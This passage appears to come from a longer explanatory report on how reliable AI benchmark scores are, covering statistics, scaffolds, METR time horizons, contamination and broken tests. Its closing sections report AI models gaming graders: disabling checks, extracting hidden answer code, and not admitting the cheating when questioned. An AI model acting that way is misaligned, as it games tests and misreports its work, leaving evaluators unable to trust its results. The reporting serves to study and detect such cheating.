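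If two independent runs each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The lowest and highest averages for gpt-oss, 74% and 80%, are therefore only about 1.4 standard errors apart. Two equally good configurations would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The gap is even less surprising because 74% and 80% were the extremes of several results.

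The formula treats the questions as a new random sample each time. When a tester repeats a run on the same 198 questions, only the model's variation from run to run can change the score, and that variation is usually smaller than the formula implies. Averaging many runs reduces it further, but does not reduce the error from the choice of questions, since a different set of 198 might have been easier or harder.

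In a paired comparison, two models are compared on each question they both answered. Suppose model A gets 158 of the 198 right, or 80%, and model B gets 146, or 74%. The difference of 12 comes entirely from questions that only one model got right. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to go to either model, and the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the number of these questions.

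If models A and B disagree on 24 questions, with A right on 18 and B on 6, the standard error of the gap is √24, or 4.9 questions, so the gap of 12 is about 2.4 standard errors. That is fairly good evidence that A is better on questions of this kind. If they disagree on 70, with A right on 41 and B on 29, the standard error is 8.4 and the same gap is only 1.4 standard errors. Comparing the models' answers question by question helps when both find the same questions hard, which is common for two versions of one model.

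A paired comparison requires the result for each question, which a leaderboard of averages does not provide. Epoch AI publishes detailed logs of most of the benchmarks it runs, so outsiders can make this comparison. Neither pairing nor extra runs will remove the effect of a difference in scaffold or memory, because that difference shifts the score in the same direction every time.

### When the service changes after the test

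Even a careful tester may measure performance that users no longer get. In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs.

The first of the three bugs appeared on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, ones set up for very long inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two bugs came from changes that Anthropic made on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes caused the step that picks the most likely next words to leave out the most likely one.

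Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Sampling error can easily hide a degradation like this. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and all of them fail, the score on a test of single questions falls by less than a point, far below the 3-point standard error on GPQA Diamond. If it affects 16% of requests and lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is about one standard error.

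Some users were affected much more than the average suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

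Users complained again in spring 2026, but this time the model and its API were working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product built around the model:

- On 4 March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten long waits. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results at medium, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
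- On 26 March, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour began clearing it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction told Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

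A benchmark run through the API would have missed all three. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the product from the public, and the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect the 3% drop. Detecting a drop that small takes a lot of testing. With a success rate of around 80%, a 3-point fall reaches two standard errors only when each version attempts about 1,400 separate tasks, although running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

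### Which score belongs to GPT-6 Astra?

In September 2026, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two very different scores on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Scores depend on how few moves a system needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best result on tasks hidden from the public was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

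The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses its private reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the private reasoning and to condense long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
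|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. In the standard harness, the score at no effort was double the score at low effort, which is hard to explain. ARC Prize reports a single run, so readers can't tell from the table whether that was chance.

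OpenAI had argued against the standard set-up before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses the changed settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so it considers them the better guide to real use.

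The foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who build a system around it. The Decoder reports that a hand-crafted scaffold helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew, and that the same combination scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a strong objection to scaffolds written for particular puzzles, but a much weaker one to the adapter, which manages memory for any long task and worked on games that OpenAI had not seen.

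Astra's 99.9% score is the better evidence of what it can do, because letting a model keep its own reasoning is a reasonable test condition and developers can buy that setup. Its 62.7% score is the right one for comparing it with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

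Even the like-for-like comparison is not perfectly neutral, because a model that relies heavily on its private reasoning loses more when the scaffold discards it. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The vendor reported this figure itself, probably from the public games, since outsiders have no access to the hidden ones. If the figure is accurate, much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the standard harness reflects how well each performs without its usual memory.

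ARC Prize now reports both conditions and names the scaffold beside each score. Epoch AI does something similar on SWE-bench Verified, adding results from Claude Code and Codex to those from its simple scaffold. Running both costs more, but each makes up for a weakness of the other. A shared scaffold makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, but it can understate the ability of models trained for a different one. Using the best scaffold for each model shows what the leading products can do, but it favors developers who put more work into their scaffolds, and tuning a scaffold to the benchmark can raise the score without improving anything else.

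Scores for finished products also reflect the developers' policies. For GDPx, its benchmark of long professional tasks, the research firm SemiAnalysis runs each model in its maker's own agent where possible. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held both models back, and that Astra ranks first when the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks are excluded. A company that wants help with chip design might prefer the second ranking, but the filters would still affect a company that needs security work.

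## Occasional success and reliable success

Even when testers keep the model, scaffold, prompt and grader the same, an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers can then report the share of tasks it solved at least once, its average success rate, or the share it solved every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers give only the average, often from a single run. A single run can't show how far apart the three figures are.

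### Counting repeated attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It comes from research on code generation, where automated tests can pick out the attempt that works. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the customer-service benchmark of the same name, proposed it for work in which people need the same result every time. When k is 1, both measures equal the average success rate.

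Suppose two systems, one steady and one variable like the pair of agents in the first section, each average 60% and attempt every task eight times.

| | Always solves the same 60% of tasks | Solves every task with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 60% | 99.9% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 60% | 1.7% |

The figures for the variable system are 1 − 0.4^8 and 0.6^8. Depending on the measure, it is either nearly perfect or nearly useless.

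In practice testers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of attempts. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With three successes in five attempts and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs. Three of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%, and only one contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed 60% would give 36%, and that shortcut is too high on average. The tester needs at least k attempts at each task and must also reset the environment between them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas hold only when earlier attempts leave nothing behind for later ones, such as a refund that the agent has already paid.

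Real systems usually fall between the two in the table. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 61% of tau-bench's retail requests on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If its chance of success had been 61% on every request, it would have solved only about 2% of them on all eight attempts, so it must have solved some requests almost always and others rarely. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k always exceeds the average success rate raised to the power k, and suggests using the gap to detect those differences.

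Newer models still have a gap between occasional and reliable success. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the 48 tasks in one category at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times. It solved none of the 18 tasks in another category, so both figures were zero and there was no gap. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the success rate is high.

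### Errors over many steps

Agents work in many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and every step has to be right, the chance of finishing a 20-step task is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 100 steps it is under 1%.

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, so it can understate the chance of finishing a long task. A coding agent that runs the tests after each edit can notice a fault and repair it. Repairing half of its errors would help as much as making half as many, because either way 2.5% of steps would leave a lasting error instead of 5%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps would rise to 0.975^20, or 60%. If it repairs four in five, the chance is 82%.

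The formula also treats the steps as equally risky and unrelated. An agent that misreads the request at the second step may do the next eighteen perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. But an agent that gets through the first ten steps is probably working on an easier task, so its chances on the rest are better than average.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method.

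METR starts with a suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, 228 of them in the current version, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less than usual. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report, and it relies on an expert's estimate instead. Agents then attempt each task several times, typically six to eight. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

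p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as t increases. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. With β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.6 it is about a tenth.

Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the second case. In March 2026, METR (2026) gave it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on TH1.1. METR also published an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, after a correction that raised it by 9%. When METR fitted one slope for all models instead of one for each, the gap between the two horizons halved. That version also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

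| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, own slope (METR, TH1.1, March 2026) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, common slope (METR, TH1.1, March 2026) | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | about 5 |
| Leading models up to Claude Opus 4.5 (*BRIDGE*, February 2026) | about 2 h | about 40 min | about 3 |

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks would take people from the pattern of models' successes, so its hours are not interchangeable with METR's. Estimates also differ between versions of METR's own task suite. When METR replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1 in January 2026, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320.

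A horizon of twelve hours describes how hard a task is, measured in human time, not how long the model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR timed had little background on each task, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

An agent can have a 50% horizon because it reliably solves some tasks of that length and reliably fails others, rather than because it has an even chance on each. GPT-5 agents, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an agent attempted a task repeatedly, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared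 with the roughly 60% expected if its chance of success depended only on the task's length.

An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, cited in Zhao's (2026) *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for the task length at which agents succeed four times out of four on half the tasks. On average, that length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task of a given length were equally hard for the agent, it would need an 84% chance of success on each run to succeed four times in a row half the time, and the horizon would shrink more than fivefold even with β = 1. Much of the apparent unreliability in the curve therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent can't do, which a user could learn to recognise.

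Zhao asks whether an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's data fit well with a constant risk per minute that a human would need for the task, which would give each agent a half-life. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably declines instead. Zhao shows that the curve of average success against task length cannot distinguish a constant risk from a declining one. Suppose that an agent gets through each hour's worth of work with probability 90% on half the tasks and 30% on the other half. Its average success is 60% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 38% on three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third, although it is constant on every task.

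Repeated runs provide some of the missing information because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao uses them to reject a constant or falling average risk for five leading models on TH1.0. On TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results need assumptions that the data can't verify, and the apparent rise in risk may only mean that human time is a rough measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Testing the same task at several lengths would be a better way to find out whether the risk actually rises.

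### Why long horizons are unstable

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. Once a model's 50% point approaches the end of this range, few tasks remain to show where its success rate drops, and results on much shorter tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%.

A few careless failures on very short tasks can distort a model's estimated time horizons. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so failures there make the fitted curve too shallow, and it falls below 80% too early and reaches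 50% too late. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, which suggests that the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons is too wide.

A few tasks can also change the result. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Errors in the human completion times also affect the horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and the longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. Agents that exploit the scorer also distort the horizon, unless METR's reviewers catch those runs.

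The shortage of long tasks also affected estimates for earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's old suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the fitted curve gave it a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

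Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves differ most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so this correction matters more for earlier models than for current ones.

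### Reliability beyond repeated runs

Success on repeated runs is only part of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. For the second, tau-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had found free of errors.

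| Dimension | How the team measured it | Change over 24 months of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, the type and order of actions, and resources used | Little |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and tool names | Modest for rewording; most models already near the maximum on the rest |
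| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task and compared the answer with the result | Confidence levels match success rates better; picking out which answers are wrong improved only on tau-bench |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules, such as wrong refunds, and rate the harm | Fewer violations |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and it rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score highly.

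Their measures are designed to be independent of accuracy, which affects how to read the trend. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady system in the earlier example scores 1 and the variable one scores 0.04. With five runs per task, the variable system would by chance succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, and its expected score would be about 0.23.

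A weak model that fails nearly every task is very consistent, and it can become less consistent as it starts solving some tasks some of the time. This may account for part of the flat trend and for some smaller models' high consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason for the smaller models' consistency, that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark.

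Accuracy does not show whether a model that sometimes fails is steady or variable, so reliability needs a separate measure. Some people object that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks.

### Which figure a user needs

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on how serious a failure is and how easily someone can detect it. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten attempts through a good test suite and keep one that works. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) uses pass^k because repeated tries are impractical in industrial maintenance.

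Pass^k is easy to misread, however, because it gives the probability of succeeding every time only when the same task recurs, as with a weekly report. A company that receives 1,000 different requests and lets an agent answer each one once will get about 400 failures from either of the 60% systems. The steady system's advantage is that its failures are predictable.

The main argument for valuing occasional success is that checking is sometimes very cheap. Suppose an agent repairs a fault on 30% of attempts, each attempt costs $2, and an automatic test identifies the good repair for almost nothing. The average cost per repair is 2 ÷ 0.3, or about $7. If an engineer has to spend $50 worth of time reading each attempt, the average rises to 52 ÷ 0.3, or about $173, which is more than the $120 it would cost to have the engineer do the whole job. At a 90% success rate, the average with review falls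 to about $58, and the agent is again cheaper than the engineer. Counting only the successful attempts would leave out the cost of the failures, which is why *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes failed attempts, recovery and review in the cost per success.

The argument is sound when the check is reliable and retries have a real chance of working. But retries don't help with a task the agent always fails, and METR's results suggest that such tasks are common. Checks can also miss errors. If a test accepts every good repair and 10% of bad ones, an agent with a 30% success rate produces 30 good repairs and 7 bad ones that pass in every 100 attempts, so 19% of the accepted repairs are wrong. At a 90% success rate, about 1% are wrong. Reliability therefore still matters when checking takes little effort, unless the check is nearly perfect.

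The 50% time horizon is a reasonable guide for work that someone will review and can do without if the agent fails. The 80% horizon is a better guide for work that nobody reviews, but it still allows one failure in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred has to collect its own evidence. It would need about 300 successes in a row on representative tasks to be 95% confident that the agent meets that standard.

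## Leaked answers, faulty tests and exploited graders

Three defects can make a benchmark score wrong even as a measure of the benchmark's own tasks. Contamination raises scores because a model can recall or look up answers it could not have worked out. Graders that a model can satisfy without doing the task also raise scores, while tests that reject correct answers lower them. A benchmark can have all three defects at once, and there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out. Repeating the test makes the score more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

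### How answers reach a model

The public text and code used to train language models may include a SWE-bench Verified task's fault report, the human-written fix and later discussion of both. A model can benefit from this material without memorising the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes.

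Answers can also leak during the test, when an agent finds them online. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from training contamination because it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. Sometimes the answer is in the test environment. CAISI found that it had left the solution to one cybersecurity task in a configuration file that agents could open.

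The effect on scores can be large. According to NIST's *Background* to CAISI's work, the evaluation company Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with SWE-bench Pro. One leading model copied the original fixes from GitHub, where the projects keep their code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark.

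Some of those 114 could be due to chance. But when a separate team blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, which is far too lopsided for chance. Without copying, the model could still do the other 237, about two thirds of the copied tasks, so treating every copied answer as a failure would underestimate it.

### Checking whether a model has seen the answers

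One check for contamination is to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 public tasks and 70% of 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance, but the new tasks may simply be harder. Giving both sets to people would help to test this. If people also score 10 points lower on the new tasks, the model's gap is not evidence of contamination.

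Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that models recalled the right file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for other files. The 53% is evidence that much of what looks like memory of the benchmark is general familiarity with popular code. *BenchChecker* (2026) mentions two variations on this comparison. Testers can compare tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, or alter the code heavily and see whether the model still produces the original fix. With either method, the tasks being compared may also differ in difficulty.

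Testers can also ask the model to reproduce the reference answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified task for 15 turns, adjusting its approach to their replies. All three reproduced the human-written fix, or word-for-word details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

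*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models a task's identifier and fragments of its description, and graded what they could recall. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. Models could recall the code of the fix or details of the tests on far fewer tasks, though still on more than 18% for every model. The weaker evidence includes knowing which files the fix changed, which a programmer who knew the project might also guess.

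A model that can recall an answer has seen it, but might have solved the task without it. Failure to recall an answer is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because the tester may not have found the right prompt, and a model can learn from an answer without being able to recite it.

An easier method is to compare the agents' successful answers with the reference answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found too little similarity for word-for-word copying, but notes that this doesn't rule out contamination. In an example from *PatchBench* (2026), an agent's patch had the same safety check in the same place as the developer's, with the same return value, but a new comment and slightly different error messages, so a plain text comparison would understate the resemblance. The method can also raise false alarms, because a small bug may have only one sensible fix.

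The best evidence that answers leaked during a test is the transcript, the record of what an agent read, wrote and ran. Language models can search thousands of transcripts, but they miss cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested such searches on planted violations, for instance by giving an agent the reference fix and telling it not to reveal that it knew the fix. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. Transcript searches will also usually miss answers a model learned in training, unless the model mentions them, as GPT-5.2 did.

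### Tests that reject correct answers

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It picked these tasks because its earlier model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious defects in their tests or descriptions.

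In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. In another 26, they checked for features that the task description doesn't mention. In one of these, the original fix repaired three faults in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one, so models often repaired that fault correctly and still failed. The remaining 7 had assorted problems.

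The 59.4% is the defect rate among the audited tasks, which were sampled from failures, so it can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Defective tests cause failures and are therefore overrepresented in such a sample. Suppose 100 of 500 tasks are defective, and a model often fails 80 of those and 60 of the 400 sound ones. An audit of those 140 tasks would find that 57% are defective, although the true rate is 20%. For SWE-bench Verified, the audit shows only that at least 82 of 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are defective.

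Tests that reject correct answers are probably rare among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit, because o3 passed those tasks consistently. But an audit of failures tends to miss tests that accept wrong answers, because those tests make failure less likely. Such an audit is therefore better at finding defects that lower scores than defects that raise them.

METR's and OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench seem to conflict because the two reviews examined different things. METR judged changes that models had written, and found hardly any valid fixes among those that had failed the tests. OpenAI asked whether a correct change could fail, and a test can be unfair in that way even if it hasn't yet rejected a correct change. OpenAI also looked only at tasks that were difficult for a strong model, where unfair tests are most likely.

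With 82 tasks close to impossible, an honest score could not go much above 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI also found evidence that models which had seen a task in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests, so there was no way to tell from the score whether those gains came from better programming or better recall. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

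Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first, software agents investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

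This estimate is a share of the whole benchmark because the filter covered every task. It could be too low, since nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions lower scores, but the audit also found tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose these lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. If the engineers were right, about a quarter of the tasks had defects that mainly reject good work, and a model could not be expected to score much above 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so either it guessed, remembered or looked up some of the missing requirements, or the engineers were too harsh on some tasks.

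OpenAI has an interest in how people judge a benchmark that grades its own models, but Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reached a similar result. They found faulty instructions or tests in 212 of the 731 tasks, or 29%. They repaired or removed 480 tasks in total, or 66%, which is much higher than OpenAI's figure because it also includes 247 tasks with problems in the grading software or test environment, mostly repaired by changing grading files, and 21 with miscellaneous edits.

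Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Models must submit one exact answer to each problem, so a correct solution fails if the answer key is wrong. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, says that scores rose across the board after the correction and rankings stayed broadly the same. That fits errors in the answer key, which affect every model that solves the problem. Contamination can also change the rankings, because it helps only models that have seen the answers.

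### Graders that a model can exploit

Automatic graders check for a sign of success, such as passing tests, and a model can sometimes produce the sign without doing the work. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. The model need not have understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score misleads people either way.

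CAISI used language models to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, one model disabled a check in the code instead of repairing the fault that triggered it. On a cybersecurity benchmark, several models caused the required effect on a server without using the weakness the task was about. Such exploits succeeded in at least 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs and 4.8% of the cybersecurity logs. Models looked up answers in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs on the two benchmarks where CAISI found this behavior.

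These percentages are small, but they are averages over several models. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini got past the grader on 5 of 498 tasks, which is worth a full percentage point. CAISI found no such cases for the other four models, but warns that its search may have missed some. Failed attempts were much more common. On another cybersecurity benchmark, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one task, and none of the guesses was right.

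*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports similar behaviour in newer models. Every model AISI checked attempted to cheat in some cybersecurity runs. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable because they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results.

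AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, but researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose work NIST describes, found that more capable models generally cheated more. They built versions of common benchmarks that no model can pass honestly, so any pass proves cheating. However, a model that cheats on an impossible task may not need to cheat on an ordinary one.

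Models cheat at different rates, which can distort comparisons between them. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench estimates how likely each model is to take a forbidden shortcut. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. If a grader has a loophole, a model that follows the rules will score lower than an equally skilled model that exploits it.

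### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the model's release, METR (2026) ran it on the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

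| Detected cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No attempt (METR discards the run) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

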